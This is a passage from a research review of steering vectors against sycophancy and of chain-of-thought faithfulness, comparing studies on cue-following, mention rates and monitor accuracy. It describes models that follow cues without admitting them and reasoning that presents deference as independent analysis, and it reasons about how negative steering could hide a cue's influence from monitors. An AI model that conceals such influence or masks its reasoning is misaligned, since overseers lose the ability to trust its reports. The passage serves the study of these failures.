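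How much steering reduced agreement with true statements also depended on the prompt. Buchan's main prompt asked the model to be "a friend having a casual conversation". With a neutral prompt, the unsteered model agreed with only 5% of the sycophantic items, so there was almost no sycophancy to remove. Steering with the same vector still reduced agreement with true statements by 30% (from 100% to 70%), compared with 3% under the casual prompt. A developer who steers all the time would therefore lose more agreement with true statements in the setting where steering helps least. The 3% may be too low, since agreement with true statements fell to 78% in another run with the casual prompt at the same strength, but the drop under the neutral prompt is large either way.

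*Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) gives more drastic examples. Under strong steering against sycophancy, a model avoided plainly affirming even uncontroversial truths, and answered one prompt with "I don't have the ability to disagree or disagree with a mathematical statement". A reader could mistake this for independence if the test contained only false claims.

A sycophancy vector does not have to capture general agreement. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes earlier work in which Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions for genuine agreement, sycophantic agreement and praise, and could steer each one independently. Buchan's model also represented sycophantic and factual agreement differently, but the steering vector overlapped about equally with both. That is not very surprising,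 because the contrast set put every YES in one group and every NO in the other. For a vector to distinguish deference from agreement, the group to be preserved has to include examples of agreement with users who are right. MONICA's examples all came from prompts with a wrong cue, so its vector may have the same problem.

A user's view may influence a model in more than one way. Baez and colleagues compared accepting a false factual claim after pushback with adopting a user's opinion after pushback. In Gemma-3-12B, the steering vectors for these two kinds of sycophancy were nearly parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.84 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In Llama-3.1-8B, the similarity was −0.11, and the factual vector could move the rate of factual sycophancy by 22 percentage points, while the opinion vector could move it by only 11. These rates combine wording and stance,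 because a language model labelled whole replies by whether they explicitly accepted the user's position, and there was again no separate chain of thought. In models like this Llama, a vector made from political opinions may do little to reduce the influence of a professor's hint on an exam question.

### Skeptics, judges and the wrong kind of evidence

If several unrelated vectors reduce sycophancy equally well, the reduction can't reveal what any of them represents. Kelkar and colleagues found something close to this. They compared a standard letter-pair vector with ready-made vectors for general roles such as Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate, none of which were made with sycophancy in mind. Each role vector is the difference between a model's activations when it plays the role and when it responds as usual. The comparison used 300 philosophy questions in which the user states an opinion.

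Averaged over the three roles, the vectors had 68% of the standard vector's effect in Gemma 2 27B and 98% in Qwen 3 32B. Kelkar and colleagues measured this effect as the change in how strongly the model favours the matching answer, using its probabilities before it writes anything. In Gemma's actual choices, the Skeptic vector lowered the sycophancy rate by 9.6 percentage points from 59.7%, and the standard vector lowered it by 8.9. All the role vectors were nearly perpendicular to the standard one, with absolute cosine similarities below 0.17.

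The 98% figure makes the Qwen result look stronger than it is. Random vectors of the same strength also reduced Qwen's sycophancy, and their effects varied so much that those of the role vectors were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. The standard vector did no better against its own random controls. Part of the apparent effect of scepticism probably comes from disturbing the model. Results for two further roles, Scientist and Contrarian, also support this explanation. Kelkar and colleagues reduced sycophancy in Gemma by steering toward these roles, but in Qwen by steering away from them.

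Kelkar and colleagues tested for contrariness only in Qwen, using eight true and eight false factual claims. With the Skeptic and Judge vectors, the model gave the correct fact in all 16 cases, as it did without steering. This is encouraging, but eight true claims are very few. Even if steering spoiled 14% of correct answers, the loss Buchan found for agreement, the model would still get all eight right about 30% of the time. Kelkar and colleagues also measured something different from Buchan. Their AI reviewer checked whether the correct fact was visible in the reply, and a model can state the right fact while sounding needlessly disagreeable.

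In one of their examples, a user writing as the philosopher John Locke asks Gemma to evaluate his view that there is no innate knowledge. The unsteered model flatters him and agrees. With the Skeptic vector, it writes "I must respectfully disagree", but it picks the same answer as before in the two-option version of the question. Kelkar and colleagues use this example only to illustrate phrasing. It is a single example and compares two response formats, but a developer who read only the free text would have thought that steering had changed the model's position.

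### Fewer wrong retreats, with corrections intact

A more selective vector might act on a smaller part of the model. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* studies attention heads, which carry information from one part of a text to another. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B factual questions, challenged the answers with a doubt such as "are you sure?", and trained a probe on each head to detect when the model was about to abandon a correct answer. They then steered the heads whose probes were most accurate.

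The share of correct answers that became wrong after the challenge fell from 40.7% to 34.4% in Gemma and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama. With random steering of the heads, the shares were 45.1% and 42.7%, so disturbance explains some of the drop in Llama, but not most of it. Accuracy before the challenge hardly changed in either model. That accuracy is close to the no-cue measurement that MONICA's tests lack, because the steered model answers each question before the user expresses any doubt.

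These figures can also be used to check for stubbornness. The published percentages are consistent with a test set of 164 questions, so one can calculate how many answers changed in each direction.

| Model | Correct at first | Correct to wrong | Wrong to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, unsteered | 86 | 35 | 19 |
| Gemma, steered | 90 | 31 | 29 |
| Llama, unsteered | 85 | 44 | 20 |
| Llama, steered | 84 | 21 | 18 |

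In Llama, steering halved the harmful changes and kept nearly all the useful ones. In Gemma, the harmful changes barely fell, and most of the gain came from extra corrections. Neither pattern suggests that the model simply became less willing to agree. The counts are small, though, and the benefit was weaker elsewhere. On ARC, a test of science questions, steering reduced Gemma's rate of harmful changes only from 52.4% to 51.5%.

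The models wrote free-form answers without a separate reasoning stage, and a language model judged the answers for factual accuracy, ignoring their phrasing. In several published examples, the steered answer is still phrased deferentially. Asked about dinosaurs, Gemma writes "You are absolutely correct to question me! My apologies" both with and without steering, but steering changes the answer that follows from wrong to right. This is the opposite of concealment, because steering stopped the model from deferring but left its deferential wording in place. A count of deferential sentences would have missed the improvement.

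While the model writes its second answer, the heads with the most accurate probes attend mostly to the user's disagreement and to the model's own apologetic phrases. If the model uses those phrases when it chooses its answer, preventing them could change the answer. But attention patterns are only correlational evidence, and the dinosaur example shows that the model can apologize and still keep its original answer.

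### When deferential wording reaches the answer

The best evidence for building a vector from spoken deference comes from the AI research company Goodfire. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, wanted a vector for capitulation, which here means changing an answer after a user says it is wrong. They worked with an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and compared three contrasts:

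- **Letter only:** the model's reply to the challenge consists of the new answer's letter or the original one.
- **Spoken:** the reply also states agreement or disagreement, as in "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" or "I disagree; I'm confident in my previous response".
- **Before and after training:** the vector is the difference between two versions of the model, one of which had become more sycophantic through preference training.

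The spoken contrast worked best. Depending on the direction and strength of steering, the model changed between 0% and 90% of its answers after a challenge, and its replies stayed coherent. A random vector lowered the rate only to 43%. The score is based on changed MMLU answers, not tone, so a vector built partly from polite phrases affected what the model chose. This suggests that steering on the wording of deference can do more than hide it.

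Saying "you're right" and deciding to give in may share much of their representation in the model, in which case averaging over full sentences captured the decision more cleanly than averaging over bare letters did. Or steering may have made the model open with "I disagree" and then choose an answer to match. One could test this by writing the same opening words for the model in every condition and steering only the rest of the reply. If the effect remains, it doesn't depend on changing those words. The distinction matters for reasoning models, because an answer that depends on the opening phrase in a short reply may depend on something else after several pages of argument.

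Fel and colleagues' other tests suggest that the vector does contain some wording. They had a language model describe the tokens that activated each vector most strongly, without telling it what the vectors were for. For the spoken vector, the descriptions mentioned stance or agreement only in the first eight layers, where the vector responded to the opening words of its own training replies. The other descriptions were about formatting, standard phrases and the boundaries of texts. On sycophantic replies in the training data, the vectors' activations closely resembled those of random vectors. A vector can therefore be very good at changing behaviour but poor at detecting it, which is a reason for caution about searches like Yang and colleagues'.

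A rate of 0% isn't obviously ideal, either, because the rate counts any change of answer, including a change from wrong to right. The challenges contained no evidence, only assertions such as "That's incorrect", so a model has little reason to change its answer in response. But the same vector might also stop it from accepting a good argument. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* therefore treats sycophancy as a problem of selectivity, so a method should be judged by which revisions it prevents.

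Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu (2026), in *From Trait Vectors to Circuits*, asked whether steering acts on the process that makes a model sycophantic. They took Chen and colleagues' sycophancy data, which pairs instructions to be sycophantic with instructions not to be, and averaged the activations over Qwen2.5-7B's responses to make a persona vector. On 64 new questions, steering against this vector lowered the mean sycophancy score from 80.2 to 38.7. When they let steering act through only 2,998 of the about 70,000 later connections between the model's components, the score was 39.4, so those connections carried about 98% of the effect. Blocking them during steering brought the score back to 80.0.

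The subgraph shows how steering works, but the model may normally become sycophantic in a different way. To test this, Miró López-Feliu and Ozbayoglu ran the model under the sycophantic instruction and replaced parts of its activations with those from the other instruction. They measured how much this reduced the model's preference for a stored sycophantic answer over a normal one. Replacing only the component along the persona vector removed 30% of the difference in this preference between the instructions. Replacing everything except that component removed 49%, and replacing the complete activation removed 81%. The model therefore does use the component along the vector, but most of the instruction's influence can act through the rest of the activation, which even strong steering can leave intact.

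The scores of 80.2 and 38.7 also provide little evidence about answers. A language model rated the text of each reply, so wording and substance both counted. The replies were only 48 tokens long, which is often just enough for an opening remark and the start of an argument, and the model that wrote them produced no separate reasoning first. A drop in these scores could come from a less flattering opening, a different opinion or both.

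In a larger comparison on 300 questions, steering during the reply closed 21% of the gap in judged sycophancy between the two instructions. Steering the model's processing of the prompt, with a vector taken from the end of the prompt, closed 54.5%, and doing both closed 75%. The two interventions differ in layer and vector as well as timing, so timing may not fully explain the difference. But if much of the model's tendency to side with the user forms before it starts writing, a vector that acts only on deferential writing will act too late to prevent it.

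## Steering a model to admit the cue changes what it says more than what it does

The vectors discussed so far are meant to make models defer less. Nguyen and colleagues instead steered models to be open about cues by mentioning them. They recorded separately whether the reasoning mentioned the cue and whether the answer followed it. In the largest of their three models, steering made mentions much more common on one dataset, while cue following hardly changed. If steering can change what a model writes about a cue without changing its answers, a developer who uses it to remove deferential sentences can't assume that the model defers less.

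### Four ways to build the vector

The models were Gemma-3 4B, Qwen-3.5 9B and Gemma-3 12B. The four cues, much like MONICA's, were a professor, metadata, a validation function and an insider tip. The questions came from GPQA, MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. GPQA questions were tested with all four cues, but MMLU and BBH questions only with the professor. Each combination of model, dataset and cue had between 129 and 165 test questions, including some where the model ignored the cue.

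Nguyen and colleagues built a vector in four ways:

- **Contrastive:** the usual difference of averages, taken between the model's own responses that mention the cue and those that don't.
- **Synthetic:** the same subtraction, but with template texts that mention or ignore the cue in place of the model's own responses.
- **Specific optimization:** a vector adjusted step by step until adding it makes the model likely to write set texts that mention the given cue.
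- **Generic optimization:** a vector adjusted in the same way, but toward one fixed text in which the model resolves to consider the hints in the problem, without naming any of them.

On MMLU, all four steering vectors raised Gemma-3 12B's rate of mentioning the professor by 24 to 28 percentage points. Yet the two optimized vectors were nearly orthogonal to the other two, with cosine similarities of at most 0.04 in absolute value when compared on GPQA. Many directions in the model's activations therefore seem able to make it mention the cue.

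The cue or dataset a vector came from also mattered little. A vector made from one cue raised mentions of another cue about as much as a vector made for that other cue. The size of the effect depended mainly on the questions and cue in the test.

### Conversions minus regressions

The models always chose the most likely next token, so each question produced one response without steering and one with it. A conversion is a question on which only the steered response mentions the cue. A regression is a question on which only the unsteered response does. The main measure is

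change in acknowledgment = (conversions − regressions) / number of questions

Subtracting regressions from conversions matters because any disturbance will make some responses gain a mention of the cue and others lose one. With the professor cue on GPQA, steering Gemma-3 12B made 22% of responses gain a mention and 16% lose one. The net gain was only 6 points, although steering changed whether the cue came up in more than a third of responses. On MMLU, 29% gained a mention and 3% lost one, which looks much more like a shift in one direction.

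The study did not test steering with random vectors, so it doesn't show how many conversions an arbitrary disturbance would cause. But a disturbance that only randomly changed which responses mention the cue would cause about as many regressions as conversions, which does not match the MMLU result.

### More mentions, similar answers

The table gives the rates before and after steering with the contrastive vector at medium strength. The values in the last column are products of published rates, so they are approximate.

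| Model and test | Mentions the cue | Gives the cued option | Hidden, share of cue-following answers | Hidden, share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 12B, MMLU, professor | 62% → 89% | 32% → 35% | 31% → 5% | 10% → 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA, professor | 55% → 62% | 66% → 62% | 39% → 37% | 26% → 23% |
| Gemma-3 12B, GPQA, all four cues | 47% → 54% | 71% → 70% | 48% → 42% | 34% → 29% |
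| Qwen-3.5 9B, GPQA, all four cues | 47% → 48% | 41% → 41% | 46% → 41% | 19% → 17% |
| Gemma-3 4B, GPQA, all four cues | 52% → 51% | 63% → 64% | 39% → 40% | 25% → 26% |

The clearest result is on MMLU, where Gemma-3 12B picked the professor's wrong option about as often as before steering, but almost always mentioned the professor in its reasoning when it did. Hidden cue following fell by about four fifths. Accuracy dropped by 7 points, so the model was not reasoning any better. Cue following rose by 3 points, or about five of the 160 questions, which could be chance or a real increase of a few points. On GPQA, where the four cues together give 548 questions, cue following barely changed.

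The cue's effect could have changed even if the rate of cue following stayed constant. Nguyen and colleagues steered the models only on prompts with a cue, so we don't know how often the steered models would have picked the cued option without one. For the professor's influence on MMLU to have vanished, the steered model would have to pick the same wrong option 35% of the time with no professor in the prompt. The unsteered model gets only 19% of MMLU questions wrong without a cue, counting all wrong options. A complete loss of influence is therefore very unlikely, but the data don't rule out a moderate change.

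The gain on GPQA came mostly from the insider tip, where mentions rose by 18 points. Mentions rose by only 1 point for the validation function, 4 for the metadata and 6 for the professor. On BBH, mentions of the professor rose by 10 points, and the share of cue-following answers that were hidden fell from 33% to 23%.

Steering did very little in the two smaller models. For Gemma-3 4B, the largest change in mentions of any GPQA cue was a 7-point drop. Qwen's results varied more. The hidden share of its cue-following answers fell from 38% to 24% with the professor cue but rose from 36% to 50% with the metadata cue. Each of these figures is based on only 50 to 100 answers, and the averages hardly changed. So the evidence that steering can change mentions separately from answers comes from one model, and it is clearest on one dataset.

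### What a mention is worth

Nguyen and colleagues count reasoning as faithful if it mentions the cue, which they acknowledge is weaker than the usual meaning of "faithful". A model can mention a professor who did not influence its answer. Steering toward mentions could produce more mentions like this, making the model seem open without showing how it chose its answer.

In the published MMLU results, steering the model to admit the cue raised the share of answers that mentioned the professor and followed him from about 22% to 33%. The share that mentioned him without following him rose from about 40% to 56%, so more than half of the net increase in mentions came from answers that did not take his advice. On GPQA, all of the net increase in mentions of the professor came from such answers.

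These extra mentions may be accurate. The model may have considered the professor's view and rejected it, which a reader would want to know. But they make a mention less useful as a warning. After steering, someone who rechecks every MMLU answer that mentions the professor would catch nearly all the cue following, but would have to recheck 89% of the answers instead of 62%. Mentions were a weak signal even before steering, when about 36% of the responses that mentioned the professor followed him, compared with 26% of those that didn't.

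Li and colleagues looked for a link between mentioning a cue and being influenced by it inside a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. They copied activations from a run without an authority cue into a run with one and measured how much this restored the model's preference for the right answer. Across 30 cases, the correlation between the amount restored and whether the reasoning mentioned the authority was 0.006. This is weak evidence that no link exists, because a sample of 30 could miss a moderate correlation, and the copying worked no better on answers the cue had changed than on control cases. Probes that measure reliance on the cue separately from its mention might provide a better test.

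The labels are another weak point because they all come from one unchecked judge, GPT-5 nano. For the professor cue, it looked for any reference to a professor, academic authority or Stanford. *Lie to Me* cites a comparison in which three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave faithfulness rates up to 12.9 points apart. On sycophancy hints, agreement between classifiers was as low as 0.06 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Judging errors that are equally common in steered and unsteered text would only make the effect of steering look smaller, but errors that differ between the two could create an apparent effect. Such a difference might explain a rise of 7 points, but seems unlikely to explain one of 27.

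The choice of layer is also poorly supported. Nguyen and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to detect mentions, then steered at the layer whose probe scored best on the test questions. Each activation contains at least 2,560 numbers and most training sets had only a few hundred examples, so every probe fit its training data perfectly, whether or not it had learned to detect mentions. On GPQA, the best probes scored between 0.61 and 0.70 on test questions, where 0.5 is chance, and higher scores did not come with larger steering effects. Some of the failures in the smaller models may come from steering at the wrong layer.

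The chosen layers for Gemma-3 12B also differed between datasets (10 for MMLU, 15 for GPQA and 3 for BBH), which makes it harder to tell whether MMLU is easier to steer or layer 10 is a better place to steer. The transfer tests suggest that MMLU is easier to steer, since even the vector from layer 3 raised mentions on it.

### A recovery rate of 46%

Nguyen and colleagues extended a slightly earlier result from *Probing and Steering Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness in Language Models* (Occhipinti, Abate and Schoots, 2026), which found directions for faithfulness in the middle and late layers of reasoning models. Steering along these directions recovered monitorability in up to 46% of cases, with collateral effects below 5%. Vectors made from texts the model had not written worked about as well as vectors made from its own responses, which agrees with the later finding on synthetic vectors.

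The 46% figure is not directly comparable to the net gain of 6 or 7 points on GPQA, because the recovery rate includes only responses that were unfaithful before steering. Responses that steering made worse are reported separately as collateral effects. The net gain includes all responses.

For Gemma-3 12B, we can calculate something like a recovery rate, which is the share of responses that did not mention the cue at first but did under steering. With the professor cue on GPQA, it is 22 out of 45, or 49%. This is higher than the best result of Occhipinti and colleagues, but the net gain was only 6 points because 16 of the 55 responses that had mentioned the professor (29%) stopped doing so. On MMLU, the recovery rate is about 76%, and about 5% of the responses that had mentioned the cue stopped doing so.

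Going the other way requires the share of responses that were unfaithful at the start. If this share is u, the recovery rate is r, and c is the share of faithful responses that steering spoils, the net change is

u × r − (1 − u) × c

If steering repairs 46% of unfaithful responses (r) and spoils 5% of faithful ones (c), the net gain is 20.5 percentage points when half of the responses were unfaithful at the start. When only a tenth were, the gain is about zero, because the few repaired responses are offset by spoiled ones from the much larger faithful group.

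Even this conversion would not make the studies fully comparable. *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi, 2026) describes the earlier work as probing and steering passages that a hint made unfaithful. Nguyen and colleagues also included responses that the cue may not have affected, and a recovered mention in one of those is worth less. A recovery rate also does not measure whether the model kept following the hint, so the 46% does not add to the evidence that mentions and answers can change separately.

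### Pushing the other way

If adding a vector makes a model mention the cue more without changing its answers, subtracting the vector might reduce mentions without changing answers either, which would hide the cue's influence rather than remove it. Suppose that subtracting the vector on MMLU cut the share of cue-following answers that mention the cue from 69% to 20%, while the model still followed the cue in 32% of all answers. The share of all answers that follow the cue without mentioning it would then rise from 10% to about 26%.

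This is an inference. Nguyen and colleagues report only positive steering strengths, and the headline results of Occhipinti and colleagues are also for steering toward faithfulness. The only reverse run seems to be in *Analysing CoT alignment in thinking LLMs with low-dimensional steering* (2026), a LessWrong post by the user edoinni. It used a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters and BBH questions with cues such as "an expert thinks that the answer is X". The vector came from about 50 responses of each kind, with activations taken around the first mention of the cue.

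With a strong push toward faithfulness, every response was either correct or mentioned the cue's influence early on. When edoinni removed the direction, the model still mentioned the cue in some responses, but typically much later in its reasoning, and it often answered wrongly without admitting the cue's influence. These results fit the prediction of concealment only loosely, because the post doesn't report rates of cue following with and without the cue. Removing the direction may also have changed how much the cue mattered, or simply made the model worse at the questions. edoinni describes the work as a few days' exploration and worries that the vector may have overfitted to the particular prompts.

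Adding a steering vector and subtracting it need not have opposite effects. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes whether adding a direction brings about a behaviour from whether removing it suppresses the behaviour, and a vector can do one without the other. In a different experiment, described in edoinni's post, a model was trained to write useless reasoning before correct answers. Subtracting the vector for this habit restored normal reasoning, but adding it changed little. In Llama 2 13B, as described earlier, adding and subtracting the sycophancy vector both lowered the probability of the sycophantic answer.

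Gemma-3 12B's response to steering is not linear. On MMLU, mentions rose by 28 points at the lowest strength, 26 at the middle one and 28 at the highest, so tripling the strength added nothing. Part of the reason may be that mentions were close to 90% and had little room left to rise. But on GPQA the rate stayed at 53% or 54% at all three strengths, far from any ceiling. Because the mention rate barely changed across the positive strengths, these results can't be extrapolated to predict the effect of negative steering.

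It is also unclear whether silencing a mention is harder or easier than producing one. Several nearly perpendicular vectors can make Gemma-3 12B mention the professor, so the model may still mention him after one of them is subtracted. But *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) found that suppressing a model's original answer was much easier than steering the model to a chosen new one. Random interventions suppressed the original answer about as often as targeted ones but almost never produced the new one. If mentions behave like those answers, almost any strong intervention might silence some of them. The GPQA regressions suggest this, since 16% of responses lost their mention of the professor even while the vector was pushing toward mentioning him.

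*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions that reliably detect a concept but steer the opposite way from what you'd expect, suppressing the concept when added and promoting it when subtracted. This reversal is less of a worry for Gemma-3 12B, where the effect of adding the vector is known, than for a vector that nobody has tested in either direction.

There is also evidence that steering effects are symmetric. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) measured how steering toward various behaviours, including sycophancy, changed the success rate of attacks on a model's safeguards. Reversing the steering approximately reversed the effects, so directions that had made attacks more successful made them less successful. Steering against mentions of the cue could well work the same way, but this still needs to be tested.

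If steering did stop the model from mentioning the cue, the remaining reasoning might show no obvious gap. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, steered along directions that predict a model's answer before it has written any reasoning. This flipped the answer in more than half of the cases. When the new answer was wrong, the model sometimes made up support for it and sometimes wrote reasoning that did not lead to it. Someone reading the made-up support would have no reason to suspect that something outside the reasoning had determined the answer.

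### The contrast set decides what moves

Reversing the sign of the acknowledgment vector does not simply produce a vector against deference. Nguyen and colleagues built the acknowledgment vector from the difference between responses that mentioned the cue and responses that didn't, and both groups contained many answers that followed the cue and many that didn't. By the published MMLU rates, about 36% of the responses with a mention followed the professor, compared with 26% of those without one. Because the groups differed so little in how often they followed the cue, the vector contains little that would change this behavior, and it is not very surprising that steering with it left the answers unchanged.

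MONICA's contrast set, by comparison, separated responses that gave the cued option from responses that didn't, so the two groups differed completely in cue following. The groups in Fel and colleagues' spoken contrast differed in the same way, and the resulting vector strongly changed OLMo's answers. A vector against deference is therefore more likely than an acknowledgment vector to affect the cue's influence, and it may also suppress mention of the cue.

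This suggests a way to separate the two effects. A developer could build one vector by comparing cue-following answers that admit deference with cue-following answers that don't. Among answers that mention the cue, the developer could then compare those that follow it with those that reject it to build a second vector. If subtracting the first vector reduced mentions but not cue following, and subtracting the second reduced cue following but not mentions, the developer would have good evidence that the model controls them separately, and could use the second vector alone. Nguyen and colleagues have released their code, so the simpler reverse test needs little more than negative steering strengths, a set of random vectors and the same questions without a cue.

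## When a cue changes the answer and the reasoning never mentions it

Steering against deferential sentences can remove a cue's influence only if the cue affects the answer through those sentences or through something inside the model that produces them. In unsteered models, cues often change answers without any such sentence appearing. A developer who removes the sentences therefore can't assume that the cue no longer influences the answer.

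In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, to questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The features changed the models' answers, but the written reasoning rarely mentioned them. Chen, Benton and colleagues ran a similar test on reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to *Lie to Me*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cues that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit cues more often, it still mentioned them in fewer than 2% of cases.

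### Two counts of the same answers

*Lie to Me* reports newer acknowledgment rates for 12 open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions from MMLU and GPQA. It counts a cue as influential if adding it changes the model's answer to the cued option. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the models acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale.

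When the cue is a professor's opinion, the acknowledgment rate depends mostly on what counts as an acknowledgment. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, applied a looser rule to the same responses. A program first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested", and three language models judged only the responses without a match. By this rule, 97.3% of the responses swayed by the professor's opinion acknowledged it. Under a stricter rule, in which Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the cue served as a reason for the answer, 53.9% did. Of 2,034 swayed responses, 883 passed only the looser rule and 2 passed only the stricter one.

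The table shows both rates for each type of cue. The last column, calculated from the published counts, is the share of all cued answers that followed the cue without acknowledging it.

| Cue | Answers changed to the cued option | Acknowledged, looser rule | Acknowledged, stricter rule | Hidden, share of all answers (looser to stricter) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professor's opinion | 34% | 97.3% | 53.9% | 0.9% to 15.7% |
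| Model's supposed earlier answer | 11% | 68.6% | 35.5% | 3.4% to 7.0% |
| Metadata | 26% | 60.4% | 69.9% | 10.2% to 7.7% |
| Grading key | 47% | 80.6% | 77.7% | 9.2% to 10.6% |
| Stolen answer key | 54% | 88.4% | 79.4% | 6.3% to 11.2% |

Of the five cues, the professor's opinion causes the least hidden cue following under the looser rule and the most under the stricter one. In a typical response that the two rules classify differently, the model notes that the professor suggested B, analyses the question and reports that it also arrives at B. A reader can see that the prompt included the professor's opinion and can ask the question again without it. But the reasoning presents the agreement as a coincidence, even though the model chose a different answer when the opinion was absent.

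Steering against deference could easily produce more responses like this. If "I will trust the professor" becomes "my own analysis also gives B", the response no longer says it relied on the professor. A judge who looks for stated reliance will record that loss, but one who looks only for mentions of the cue will record no change.

Some of the changed answers would probably have changed without the cue. *Lie to Me* also tested a sixth cue, which only reordered the options so that the target came first. It moved 186 answers to the target, or about 3% of the total. If chance moves a similar number of answers under every cue, it accounts for about a tenth of the professor cases but more than a quarter of the 650 cases in which the prompt claimed the model had given an answer before. That cue's low acknowledgment rate may be partly due to answers that changed by chance.

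Rates from different studies are hard to compare. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in the test by Chen, Benton and colleagues, and 74.8% or 94.8% in Young's, depending on the scoring rule. Young's cues were also more explicit, and the model may have been a different version. Comparisons between cues or models within one study are safer, though they can also change with the rule. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models under the looser rule and seventh under the stricter one.

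*Lie to Me* also used a rougher keyword count, which found mentions of the cue in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final replies. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. Even without steering, then, people who see only the final reply miss most of the acknowledgments that steering might remove from the reasoning.

Smaller models without special training in reasoning often fail to mention the cue even in their chain of thought. Zaman and Srivastava found that three such models left it out of at least 80% of the answers it had changed. They then drew many responses to each question to see whether any mentioned it. With a professor cue, Gemma-3 4B had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning the professor at least once in 16 responses that followed the cue. They take this as a sign that a response that omits the cue is often incomplete rather than unfaithful.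 But a single response may still be unlikely to mention the cue. If the chance of a mention were the same for every question, 13% per response would be enough to reach about 90% in 16 responses.

### Cues that models have to find or infer

A model can easily mention a professor's opinion at the top of a question. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, tested less obvious cues on 15 open-weight models with up to 1.6 trillion parameters. They asked each model for a position on an issue, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included a cue that reveals which side the user prefers. A short summary may state the preference directly, or the model may have to infer it from raw material such as emails or browser history. The material appears either in the user's message or as the result of a tool call, which is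 how a model requests information from other software.

Gema and colleagues checked whether the model stated in its reasoning that it would tailor its answer to the preference, which is closer to verbalized deference than to a mere mention. All 15 models made such statements less often when they had to infer the preference. They also made them less often when the preference came from a tool result instead of the user's message, even though the cue's text was the same. The share of all answers that followed the preference without such a statement was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool results, depending on the model.

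The two OLMo models rarely stated a decision to tailor their answers to preferences from tools, but they also rarely followed those preferences, so they had low rates of following one without stating it. GPT-OSS often followed cues and seldom stated it, so a reader of its reasoning would more often miss a cue's influence.

Some answers that seem to follow a cue may match it by coincidence. Gema and colleagues kept only cases in which the model didn't commit to a side without the cue. But each issue appeared with cues in both directions, so a model that ignored the cues and always took the same side would match half of them without making any decision to follow them that it could report. The OLMo results suggest that such matches aren't very common, because those models would otherwise have followed the tool cues more often. In other models, coincidence could still explain part of the difference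 between strong and weak cues.

The reasoning was also of little help to an automated monitor. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna read transcripts and estimated whether the model had tailored its answer. It scored 0.71 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance. Access to the reasoning raised its score by only 0.01 to 0.02 for cues in the user's message, and did not clearly improve it for cues from tools. For GPT-4o-mini, a weaker monitor, the reasoning added 0.02 to 0.03 in all conditions.

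Instructing the models to name the source of every relevant piece of information and explain how it shaped the answer didn't reliably fix this. When Gema and colleagues tried it, the gap between tool results and user messages narrowed in seven models, but in four of them this was mainly because the models silently followed the user-message cues more often.

A steering vector made from sentences about users and professors might transfer poorly to cases such as a model inferring a preference from old emails, because the model then has no suggestion to quote and nobody to explicitly agree with.

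### Reasoning reduces sycophancy and masks some of what remains

Models are mostly less sycophantic when they reason before answering, even though their written reasoning can leave out a cue. In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave six models about 6,000 questions, some factual and some matters of opinion. The models answered directly or after step-by-step reasoning, with a suggestion from the user, one from a Stanford professor, or none.

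In most comparisons, models followed the suggestion less often after reasoning. On factual questions that Qwen2.5-7B had answered correctly without a cue, it adopted the professor's wrong answer 84% of the time when answering directly and 21% of the time after reasoning. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose with reasoning, from 16% to 25%. All six models date from early 2025 or before, so the effect sizes may be different in current models.

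For three of the models, Feng and colleagues also classified the flaws in reasoning that ended with the suggested answer. On factual questions, the most common flaw was inconsistency, where the reasoning supports another option, or none, but abruptly concludes with the suggested one. On matters of opinion, it was one-sidedness, where the model lists the advantages of the suggested choice and omits its disadvantages. A close reader may notice an abrupt reversal without knowing about the professor, but a one-sided case for a reasonable choice looks like ordinary advice.

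These flaws are weaker evidence of masking than they might appear. The suggested answer to a factual question was always wrong, so any argument for it had to contain a flaw, even without the suggestion. Comparing this reasoning with reasoning that reached the same wrong answers without a suggestion would show which flaws the cue makes more common.

Feng and colleagues also studied cases in which the models followed the suggestion when answering directly but not after reasoning. In most of these cases, the reasoning appeared to ignore the suggestion entirely. A model's reasoning can therefore omit a cue whether the model resists the cue or follows it.

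### Moving the reasoning to a prompt without the professor

A cue that the reasoning never mentions might act in at least two ways. It could change the final choice without affecting the reasoning, or it could change the argument that leads to the choice. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues tested this in *Thought Branches* with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B.

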